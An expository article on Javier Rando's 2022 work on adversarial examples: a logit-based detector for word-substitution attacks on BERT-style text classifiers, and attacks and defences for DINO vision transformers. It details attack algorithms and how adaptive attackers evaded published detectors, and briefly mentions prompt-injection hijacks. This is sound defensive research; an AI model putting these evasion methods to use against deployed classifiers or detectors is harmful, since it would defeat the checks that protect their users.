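# Javier Rando's early work on adversarial attacks against text classifiers and vision transformers

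## Adversarial examples and their detection before 2022

Javier Rando is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems fail under attack. In 2022, as a master's student at ETH Zurich, he co-wrote two papers about classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) built a detector for texts reworded to mislead a classifier. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) attacked image classifiers built on vision transformers trained on unlabelled images, and tested several defences.

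Both papers contributed to an almost decade-old debate about whether altered inputs carry some trace that a second model can use to recognise them. By 2021, attackers who knew how the published image detectors worked had defeated one after another.

### Small changes, wrong answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong while a person still reads or sees it as before. Mosca and colleagues write the first half of this as

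x' = x + Δx, with arg max f(x) = y ≠ y' = arg max f(x')

Here x is the original input, Δx is the change to it, f(x) is the list of scores the model f gives to the classes, and "arg max" picks the class with the highest score. The formula requires only that the predicted class change. There is a separate condition that the meaning should stay the same, which takes a different form for images and text.

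For images, researchers usually limit how much any pixel value may change. This limit, ε, is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and is commonly 8/255, or about 3% of the range. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example, a photograph of a panda altered to fool the image classifier GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, though a person sees no difference between the two. Each pixel changed by the smallest amount that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

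Goodfellow and colleagues computed that change in one step:

Δx = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in that direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this shifts the output by ε·m·n. Because n can be enormous (a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers), many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output even though ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. Later attackers mostly used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step many times at a smaller size and keeps each pixel within ε of its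 original value.

Text has no such measure of how much an input has changed. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, instead required that human readers give the altered text the same label, that its meaning stay the same, and that it read as natural, grammatical language. In one example, their program, TextFooler, altered a line from a film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which flipped the classifier's output between positive and negative.

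The method for altering pixels does not carry over directly to text, because words are discrete. A pixel's value can change from 0.500 to 0.507, but there is no similarly small change to the word "totally". Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker with access to the model can still use gradients to find the words that matter most. However, gradients do not provide a replacement that is a real word and fits the sentence, so attackers search for one.

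TextFooler conducts this search using only queries to the model and the confidence scores it returns. It first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much their removal lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. Starting with the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much by an automatic measure of similarity, and tries the rest. If any of them flip the prediction, it keeps the one closest in meaning. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

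TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% on a set of long film reviews while changing 6.1% of the words. Much of this drop came from ranking the words by their influence on the model's prediction. On a set of shorter reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random, accuracy was still 68.3%. A successful attack on text therefore tends to depend on a few influential words, and the detector that Rando worked on looks for these words.

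Altered reviews may not keep their meaning as well as the formula suggests. In a sample of 100, human raters' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement between raters, but others probably occurred because the alteration changed the review's meaning.

### Logits and the attacker's knowledge

A classifier first gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, for example, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 88% and 12%. The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Attackers and defenders both prefer to work with logits because a confident model's probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, which makes the differences between one confident answer and another almost disappear.

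How well an attack tests a defence depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, as Goodfellow and colleagues could. In a transfer attack, which is a weaker test, the attacker crafts the input on one model and uses it against another. This often works even when the two models have different designs, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) wrote in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

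An attacker with white-box access to a classifier knows all its parameters but may not know that a detector is also in use. Catching such an attacker is a white-box test only with respect to the classifier. It does not show whether the detector can withstand an adaptive attack, in which the attacker also tries to evade detection.

### Training for robustness

One family of defences tries to make the model itself robust, so that it gives the right answer on altered inputs too. Its main method is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in the form that later work adopted:

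min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that maximizes the loss L for each training example x with its correct label y. The outer part is the training, which chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data (the E). In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, so each training step includes an attack on the current model.

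Adversarial training is partly effective. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack, where an ordinary network falls close to zero. But the method takes more computing time and requires larger networks. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 96.2% of these correctly, while an adversarially trained one classified 87.3% correctly. Early gains for text were small. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's output, its accuracy under attack on short reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

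Adversarial training has held up better than most other defences. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists a version of it among the few that kept any advantage once researchers began using adaptive attacks.

### Detectors and how they fell

The other family of defenses leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, either a second model or a statistical test, to identify adversarially altered inputs. This avoids retraining the classifier, and accuracy on unaltered inputs falls only when the detector raises a false alarm.

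Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and evaded all of them. Several had looked excellent, including a neural network trained to tell clean images from altered ones, which caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra class, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever the detector would flag the image. An attack that makes this function output an ordinary wrong class fools both models. It succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger than when the attacker ignored the detector.

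Another detector relied on a statistical difference between clean and adversarial images that turned out to be an artifact of the dataset. Border pixels in the digit images are nearly always exactly zero, and standard attacks change them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off and flagged inputs on which the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the altered inputs in the first adaptive attack. After Carlini and Wagner changed the attack's objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They still called this the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken, because the attack now needed changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though these were still invisible. Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst. Carlini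 and Wagner concluded that future work should use strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defence fails, test on more than handwritten digits, and report how many attacks a detector catches at a low rate of false alarms.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, made the most promising attempt after that, and both of Rando's 2022 papers cite it. The three worked at ETH Zurich. Their test looks at the lead that the predicted class y holds over another class z, which is the difference between the two logits. It adds random noise to the input many times and measures how much of that lead disappears on average:

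loss of lead = [f_y(x) − f_z(x)] − E[f_y(x + noise) − f_z(x + noise)]

The test adds noise to an image and measures how much the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks. For an unmodified image, the lead should barely change. The test is based on the conjecture that an adversarial example sits in a narrow region that the attack has fitted to the exact pixels, so noise pushes the scores back towards the true class. The test flags the input if the lead over any other class shrinks by more than a threshold, after scaling for the change that is normal between those two classes.

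On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues' test detected 99.1% of PGD attacks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images. They also tried an adaptive attack that averaged its steps over noisy copies of the image. Against this attack, detection on the same network fell to 71.4% and the false alarm rate rose to 4.5%. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it.

Tramèr and colleagues overturned that conclusion a few months later, when they broke thirteen published defences, including the Roth test. They explained that PGD gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead, which noise then reduces. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop just across the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the answer back. The loss of lead is large in both cases, but this is a property of those particular attacks, and an adversarial example need not be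 overconfident or close to a boundary.

So they picked a genuine image of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. Detection dropped to 17%. When they also averaged the matching over noise, detection dropped to 0% and the classifier was wrong every time. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise but kept the usual objective, which keeps producing overconfident examples.

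Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had already independently found much the same attack. They then trained a new detector on logits from their own attack's adversarial examples, and it caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. A new attack adapted to this detector cut the detection rate to 1.7%. After many rounds of retraining the detector and attacking it again, the rate was 2.9%. They concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples.

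The evidence comes from only one network and one dataset of small images, but it is the most serious objection that any later detector based on logits must answer. It was unclear whether the objection applied to text, because matching logits closely takes gradient descent over pixels, and an attacker who has to choose among synonyms has much coarser control.

Almost no paper on defences included an adaptive attack in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke the thirteen defences they studied, mostly because the defenders had reused an attack built for some earlier defence. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) repeated the advice to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. Rando and colleagues knew this history and warned in their paper that an attacker who learns of a defence may craft an adaptive attack to overcome it.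 *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) found that the difficulty persists for text classifiers when hostile instructions are planted in their inputs.

### Rando at the start of 2022

According to his CV, Rando studied for a degree in mathematical engineering in data science at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona from 2017 to 2021. He spent a year of it at the Technical University of Munich, where his three co-authors on the text paper worked. His first publication, in 2020, examined how unevenly Wikipedia covers floods. That year he co-founded EXPAI, a company that made tools for explaining the predictions of AI models, and became its chief technology officer. In 2021 he began a master's in computer science at ETH Zurich.

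## Detecting altered text from changes in a classifier's logits (ACL 2022)

Rando and his Munich co-authors, Edoardo Mosca, Shreyash Agarwal and Georg Groh, presented their detector for altered text at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Dublin in May 2022. Earlier detectors based on logits had all dealt with images, and the four wanted to know whether the idea would work for text.

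Their hypothesis is that each word replaced in a word-level attack should have an unusually large effect on the classifier. An attacker replaces as few words as possible to preserve the text's meaning, so those few replacements have to change the classifier's answer on their own. In an ordinary review, many words point to the same answer, so removing one usually doesn't change it. A detector could therefore remove words one at a time and check whether the answer changes. TextFooler begins its attacks in the same way.

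### One score per word

Mosca and colleagues call their measure the Word-level Differential Reaction, or WDR. For the word xᵢ in a text x, it is

WDR(xᵢ, f) = f(x∖xᵢ)_y* − max over y ≠ y* of f(x∖xᵢ)_y

Here y* is the class that the classifier f predicts for the full text, and x∖xᵢ is the text with the word xᵢ replaced by an unknown-word token. The first term is the logit of y* after this replacement, and the second is the highest logit of any other class. The score is the first minus the second, so it is negative when replacing the word changes the predicted class.

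Mosca and colleagues illustrate this with a negative review that calls a film "absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and a "sick joke". The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier then labelled the review positive. When "worst" is removed from the original review, the logits are 1.68 for negative and −1.75 for positive, so the score is 1.68 − (−1.75) = 3.43. Removing the word halves the lead of negative over positive but doesn't change the prediction. When "tough" is removed from the altered review, the logits are −1.50 for positive, the class predicted before the removal, and 2.14 for negative. The score is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64, and the prediction changes back to negative.

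| Word removed | Lead of the predicted class, original review | Lead of the predicted class, altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The hypothesis concerns the swapped words, but the example suggests that the altered review is sensitive to the removal of other words too. Removing "absolutely", which the attack didn't change, reduces the lead by 3.23 in the altered review but by only 0.03 in the original.

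Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They hid up to 20 words of each text, one at a time, and measured how far hiding each word moved the classifier's internal representation. Altered texts moved about 1.9 times as far as unaltered ones, and the ratio was almost the same whether they hid the most influential words or random ones. Part of WDR's signal therefore probably comes from texts that lie close to the boundary between two classes, where losing almost any word matters. Attacks that stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes tend to leave a text there, but other attacks need not, as Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out for images.

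### From scores to a detector

Mosca and colleagues trained a second model to detect altered text, rather than flagging any text with a negative score. They ran an attack on each original text to get one altered version, which gave them equal numbers of both. They then computed the WDR of every word in every text and trained the detector to tell original from altered texts using only these scores.

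To make scores from different texts comparable, the method sorts each text's scores in ascending order, which puts the most suspicious first regardless of word position, and pads the lists from short texts with zeros to a fixed length. The detector receives only these scores, not the words. Each word yields one score regardless of the number of classes, so a detector trained on a two-class task also runs on a four-class task.

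The choice of detector made little difference. Mosca and colleagues tried six standard types on film reviews, training each on 1,500 original and 1,500 altered texts. All six had F1 scores between 90.4 and 92.4 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that are flagged). The similar results suggest that most of the useful information is already in the sorted scores. They chose the best detector, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their version had 29 trees, each with at most three levels of splits.

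To see what the detector had learned, Mosca and colleagues applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. The first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence, and negative values pushed the detector towards "adversarial". They take this as support for their hypothesis, since swapping two or three words is enough to fool the classifier on most texts. The result shows that the detector relies mostly on a few extreme scores, but not that those scores belong to the swapped words. Sorting discards which word each score came from, and a text near the decision boundary could produce the same pattern.

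### Tests on new classifiers, texts and attacks

To check whether their detector worked beyond the attack it was trained on, Mosca and colleagues trained it in one setting and tested it in others without retraining. They used four datasets: long film reviews from IMDb, short ones from Rotten Tomatoes, customer reviews from Yelp, and news items from AG News, which a classifier sorts into four topics. The four target classifiers were BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and two older kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a CNN.

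They used four attacks, all of which replace words. One was TextFooler. The other three work as follows:

- PWWS, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019), finds the synonym for each word that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right class. It orders the replacements by that drop and by how much the classifier relies on the word.
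- IGA, the Improved Genetic Algorithm, mutates sentences at random and promotes those most likely to change the prediction.
- BAE uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the surrounding words.

For comparison, they ran what they considered the best existing detector, Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions (FGWS). Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues found that attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones (*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, 2020). In IMDb reviews altered by PWWS, the new words were typically about twelve times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced. FGWS therefore swaps each rare word for a more frequent one with a similar meaning, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its prediction falls by more than a set amount.

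In one example from Mozes and colleagues, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier's answer went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. FGWS put "smart" and "sweet" back, which restored the original answer. The researchers left open whether FGWS would work against attacks that do not favour rare words.

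The table gives F1 scores for selected settings. The WDR detector was trained only on the first setting, and its scores are averages over 30 random splits of the training data.

| Classifier | Texts | Attack | WDR | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.1 | 89.5 |
| BERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| CNN | IMDb | PWWS | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | PWWS | 93.1 | 89.5 |
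| BERT | Yelp | PWWS | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 86.0 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | IGA | 88.5 | 83.8 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 74.1 | 78.9 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 68.5 | 29.4 |

Much of what the detector learned carried over to the thirteen settings it had not seen, where its F1 averaged 84.9, according to the conference poster by Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), *This Is a Suspicious Reaction!* A second detector, trained only on news items, scored 91.4 on IMDb reviews, almost as high as the one trained on those reviews.

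Over all 28 settings, 14 for each of the two detectors, WDR beat FGWS by 8.96 points on average. Mosca and colleagues count 22 wins and 5 losses, which omits one setting, but the means in their results show 23 wins. Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from the six settings that used BAE. The 14 settings with PWWS had a mean gain of only 0.8 points and included all five losses. FGWS relies on rare words to detect altered text, but the words BAE substitutes suit the context and need not be rare. WDR's main advantage over FGWS was that it did not depend on word rarity.

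Both detectors had trouble with Rotten Tomatoes, where WDR's F1 scores ranged from 68.5 to 75.8. These reviews average about 20 words, so the classifier's prediction for an unaltered review may depend on a single word such as "dull", and removing that word changes the prediction just as removing an adversarial word would. Most of the errors were false alarms. Against PWWS, WDR still caught 85.1% of the attacks, but its F1 of 74.1 implies that it also flagged more than a third of the unaltered reviews.

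### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the texts in every test were attacks. With the default threshold on IMDb, the detector caught 95.2% of the PWWS attacks and wrongly flagged 10.5% of the unaltered reviews, so about nine in ten of the texts it flagged were attacks. That share would be lower if attacks were rarer.

Suppose instead that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, the detector would catch 952 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 104,900 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, so anyone checking them by hand would read more than a hundred unaltered reviews for each attack.

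Mosca and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a missed attack would be disastrous, particularly if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. At the lowest threshold for which they give figures, the detector catches 98.4% of attacks and flags 17.7% of unaltered reviews. In the example above, this catches 32 more attacks but raises about 72,000 more false alarms, and the ratio gets worse as attacks become rarer. Half of the alarms in the example would be real only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.1%, a hundredth of the lowest rate they list. Carlini and Wagner asked for results at low false-alarm rates in 2017 for a similar reason.

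### The cost of one run per word

To score a text, the detector has to run the classifier once for every word. Jin and colleagues give average lengths of 43 words for AG News and 215 for IMDb, so a typical film review takes over 200 runs instead of one. An attacker may need even more, since TextFooler queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per IMDb review. But the attacker makes those queries only for the texts under attack, while the detector has to check every text that comes in.

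In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared running times on 2,444 news items. The classifier alone took 8.9 seconds and WDR took 384.1, about 43 times as long, which matches the average number of words per item. Their own detector, RTD-Guard, took 35.3 seconds. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model had replaced, to pick out the five most suspicious words. It then hides all five at once and treats a large shift in the classifier's confidence as a sign of attack. This takes two runs of the classifier whatever the length of the text, and the detector needs no examples of attacks to learn from.

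### How WDR has held up

The same comparison shows that WDR still detects standard attacks well. Zhu and colleagues tested it on three datasets and four word-level attacks, and its F1 score was between 91.1 and 96.2 in all twelve combinations. RTD-Guard did better in eleven of them, but by at most 3.7 points. The strongest argument against using WDR on longer texts today is the amount of computation it needs.

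Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested WDR on more kinds of classifier and got less even results. Its F1 ranged from 88.5 to 97.1 on AG News, from 80.7 to 95.0 on IMDb, and from 69.8 to 80.7 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences of about 20 words. They tuned WDR for the best results, so these figures do not show whether a detector transfers without retraining, but the figures do confirm that short texts are a weakness.

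Mosca and colleagues designed WDR to detect swapped words. They guessed that it might also catch attacks that introduce typos, since a misspelt word must also carry unusual weight if it changes the classifier's answer, but they left this untested. Zhang and colleagues also tested WDR against two such attacks and confirmed the guess, with scores between 88.5 and 93.4 on AG News and between 81.1 and 94.6 on IMDb.

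Zhang and colleagues proposed a detector similar to WDR. It hides a word, uses a language model to fill the gap with a plausible one, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. One version applies the WDR formula to the refilled texts. The basic version's F1 gains over WDR were largest on the short SST-2 sentences and, among the classifiers, on ALBERT, a lightweight version of BERT. On IMDb reviews classified by BERT, WDR was slightly better at detecting PWWS and TextFooler attacks.

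Tuck and Verma are more critical. They write that detectors that use a classifier's outputs often overfit to particular attacks, and they cite WDR as the example. But they did not run WDR in their own experiments, and the existing results support this claim only in part. The detector trained on PWWS did better against TextFooler than against PWWS. On AG News, however, it scored 93.1 against PWWS but 81.0 against BAE.

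In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) retested WDR on PWWS attacks, again with half of the texts altered and a separate detector trained for each set of texts. Accuracy was 92% to 94% on AG News and 80% to 88% on IMDb. On Rotten Tomatoes it ranged from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 77%, depending on the classifier. FGWS reached 82% to 84% on Rotten Tomatoes, so this older method, which needs less computation, looks like the better choice for very short texts.

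None of these figures come from attacks designed to evade WDR. Mosca and colleagues made such adaptive attacks a priority for future work, and the last slide of their ACL talk lists resilience to them as an open question. They also suggested that defences like theirs could lead to attacks that no longer depend on a few words. Spreading an attack's influence over more words would weaken the signal that WDR relies on, but each extra replacement makes it harder to preserve the meaning and grammar.

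Rusert targeted the detector itself, provoking false alarms while the classifier still answered correctly. This lowered WDR's accuracy on unaltered texts by about 39 points on average. The false alarms don't help an attack on the classifier evade detection, but they are a serious problem because the people who check them may stop trusting the detector, whose ordinary false-alarm rate is already too high when attacks are rare.

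## Attacks and defences for vision transformers trained with DINO (ICML workshop 2022)

Rando wrote his second 2022 paper with Nasib Naimi, Thomas Baumann and Max Mathys, also at ETH Zurich. They presented it as a poster at an ICML workshop on adversarial machine learning in Baltimore. Using one graphics card, they investigated whether image models that learn without labels are harder to fool, and whether someone with little computing power could defend such a model without retraining it.

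The text detector used logits, but here the group studied the latent representation, which comes one step earlier in the network. It is the list of numbers that the main part of the network (the backbone) produces for a picture and passes to a small classification head.

### Vision transformers and DINO

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The tokens then go through layers of self-attention, in which each token takes in information from all the others. An extra token, called the class token, gathers information about the whole picture, and the head computes the logits from this token.

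The first vision transformers needed huge numbers of labelled pictures. In 2021 Caron and colleagues removed that need with DINO, a training method that uses two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". The two copies receive different crops of the same picture, and each spreads its probability over a set of categories that have no fixed meaning. Training adjusts the student to minimise

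−Σₖ p_teacher(k) · log p_student(k)

This sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. Caron and colleagues found that self-attention in the trained network picks out the outlines of objects, even though the network was trained without labels. If DINO models rely on features that people also recognise, changes that people can't see might affect them less. Rando and his co-authors set out to test this.

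### White-box attacks on ImageNet

Rando and colleagues compared a ViT-B/16 model trained with DINO to a ViT-B/16 trained on labels. They also tested a smaller DINO model, ViT-S/16, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They used 3,000 images sampled at random from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, although one caption refers to the whole validation set.

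They used three white-box attacks: PGD, Goodfellow and colleagues' single step (known as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit per pixel. It looks for a small change δ that still succeeds, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · max( f_y(x + δ) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x + δ), 0 )

The first term is the size of the change across the whole image. The second is the true class y's lead over the other classes, which falls to zero once another class scores as high. The constant c, here 50, sets how much weight causing a misclassification has relative to keeping the change small.

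| Accuracy (%) | DINO ViT-S/16 | DINO ViT-B/16 | Supervised ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 76.8 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 47.8 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 17.3 | 8.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 24.3 |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 43.9 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

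The results only partly support the conclusion by Rando and his co-authors that DINO models show no significant difference in robustness from supervised ones. It holds for PGD at ε = 0.03 (close to the usual 8/255), which reduced the accuracy of both large transformers to almost zero. But under FGSM at the same ε, the supervised model kept 17.3% accuracy and the DINO model 1.8%, a gap far too large to be chance on 3,000 pictures. At ε = 0.001 the DINO model was ahead, by 9.1 points under PGD, though it was 2.3 points behind on unaltered pictures.

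However, the FGSM gap is poor evidence that supervised training is safer. PGD nearly always finds a change within the same limit that fools the supervised model, so FGSM's one large step often misses changes that would work. This step can be erratic. ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM rose from 8.0% to 24.3% when ε increased from 0.03 to 0.1, although the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does. The DINO model's lead at ε = 0.001 is harder to dismiss, but the two transformers came from different software repositories, and other differences in their training may have contributed.

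The group also crafted PGD images at ε = 0.03 against each model and tested them on the others. The attacks transferred well between the two DINO models. The smaller model's accuracy was 5.2% on images crafted against the larger one, and the larger model's was 12.5% on images crafted against the smaller. Attacks crafted against the supervised ViT-B/16 transferred much less well, and the DINO models still classified about 47% of those images correctly.

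Attacks from the large DINO model also worked better on ResNet-50 than attacks from the supervised transformer, leaving 48.5% accuracy instead of 59.7%. Attacks from ResNet-50 left the DINO model with 68.4% accuracy and the supervised one with 74.9%. Rando and his co-authors took this to mean that self-supervision makes attacks transfer better between transformers and convolutional networks. They based this on only one pair of models, but later work fits the finding. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes attacks built to disrupt the features of DINO and another self-supervised model, which transferred to many kinds of network better than earlier methods did.

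### Where attacked pictures end up

To see what PGD does inside the network, the group examined the small DINO model's latent representation, which consists of the class tokens from the last four layers (1,536 numbers in total). They used UMAP, which projects such vectors into two dimensions, to plot original images alongside their altered copies.

The altered copies formed groups separate from the originals but stayed close to originals of their true class, even though the classifier misclassified all of them. Rando and his co-authors inferred that a simple linear layer might tell altered pictures from clean ones, and might even recover the right class, with no change to the backbone. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances between points in 1,536 dimensions, so they still needed to build such a layer and test it.

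### Three defences with a frozen backbone

For the defences, the group moved to an easier task. They merged 311 ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, birds and crabs, with 93,600 training pictures and 3,600 for validation. They froze the weights of the ViT-S/16 backbone and trained only the head. A head with a single linear layer reached 97.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

They first tried adversarially training only the head. A linear head generalised badly, so they switched to one with three hidden layers. This worked for small ε but failed as ε grew. Judging by their maps, PGD had pushed images into a region of the latent space where the frozen backbone mixes the classes together, so no head could separate them.

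The second defence was ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2017. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacks depend on the model being trained, so the model can learn to produce weak attacks instead of learning to resist strong ones. Ensemble adversarial training avoids this by adding attack images from other models that stay fixed. Rando and his co-authors used one such model, a stand-in trained on the same nine classes, and drew clean and attack images with equal probability.

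The third defence, an ensemble of specialised networks, followed from the maps. A detector, a single linear layer on the 1,536 numbers, estimates the probability that a picture is altered. If the probability is above 50%, the picture goes to a head trained only on altered pictures; otherwise it goes to the ordinary head.

The table gives accuracy for versions trained on PGD images at ε = 0.03.

| Test | No defence | Ensemble adversarial training | Specialised heads |
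|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 97.3 | 93.3 | 96.9 |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 88.6 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 1.5 | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 3.1 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 86.6 | 5.7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03, crafted on ViT-B/16 | 7.7 | 66.0 | 43.3 |
| Average over the eight attacks | 24.0 | 87.3 | 72.6 |

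In the paper's main result, ensemble adversarial training raised average accuracy under attack from 24.0% to 87.3% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4 percentage points. Reproducing these averages requires counting the transfer attack from ViT-B/16 as the eighth test. Without it, average accuracy rises from 26.3% to 90.3%.

### Why 87.3% is weaker than it looks

None of the attacks in the table took the defence into account. Rando and his co-authors crafted the first seven on the undefended classifier and the eighth on a different model, so the scores apply to an attacker who doesn't know a defence exists. They label these attacks black-box and list adaptive attacks among the questions they left open.

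The scores also look odd. After ensemble adversarial training, the classifier was right on 98.7% of PGD images but only 93.3% of unaltered ones, even though the attack is meant to make the animals harder to identify. The gap was larger for the specialised head, which classified 99.86% of PGD images correctly but only 0.61% of unaltered ones, when guessing among nine classes would give 11%.

The most likely explanation, inferred from these figures, is that the heads had learned to recognise the perturbation. PGD moves a picture away from its true class in a fairly regular way, and a head that has seen thousands of examples can work out the class from that pattern. Unaltered pictures don't have the pattern, so the same rule gives a wrong answer almost every time. If so, an attacker who changed the pattern would defeat the head. The test with images crafted on ViT-B/16 also supports this explanation,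 because accuracy fell from 98.7% to 66.0% even though the attack method and ε were the same as in training.

The detector has a similar weakness. It was 99.5% accurate on PGD images at ε = 0.03 but 56.5% accurate on Carlini-Wagner images, where guessing gives 50%. It therefore sent most of the Carlini-Wagner images to the ordinary head, which explains the 5.7% in the table. A version trained on PGD images at ε = 0.001 was 72.5% accurate on Carlini-Wagner images but only 73.4% accurate on PGD images at ε = 0.03.

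The failed adversarial training may be the best evidence of how these defences would perform against an adaptive attack. It was the only experiment in which PGD targeted the current, defended classifier, and the classes stopped being separable at the larger values of ε. The separation in the first maps came from attacks on a fixed, undefended head. An adaptive attacker could merge the classifier and detector into one function, as Carlini and Wagner did, which would be easy here because the detector is a single linear layer.

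### Tramèr's test for detection claims

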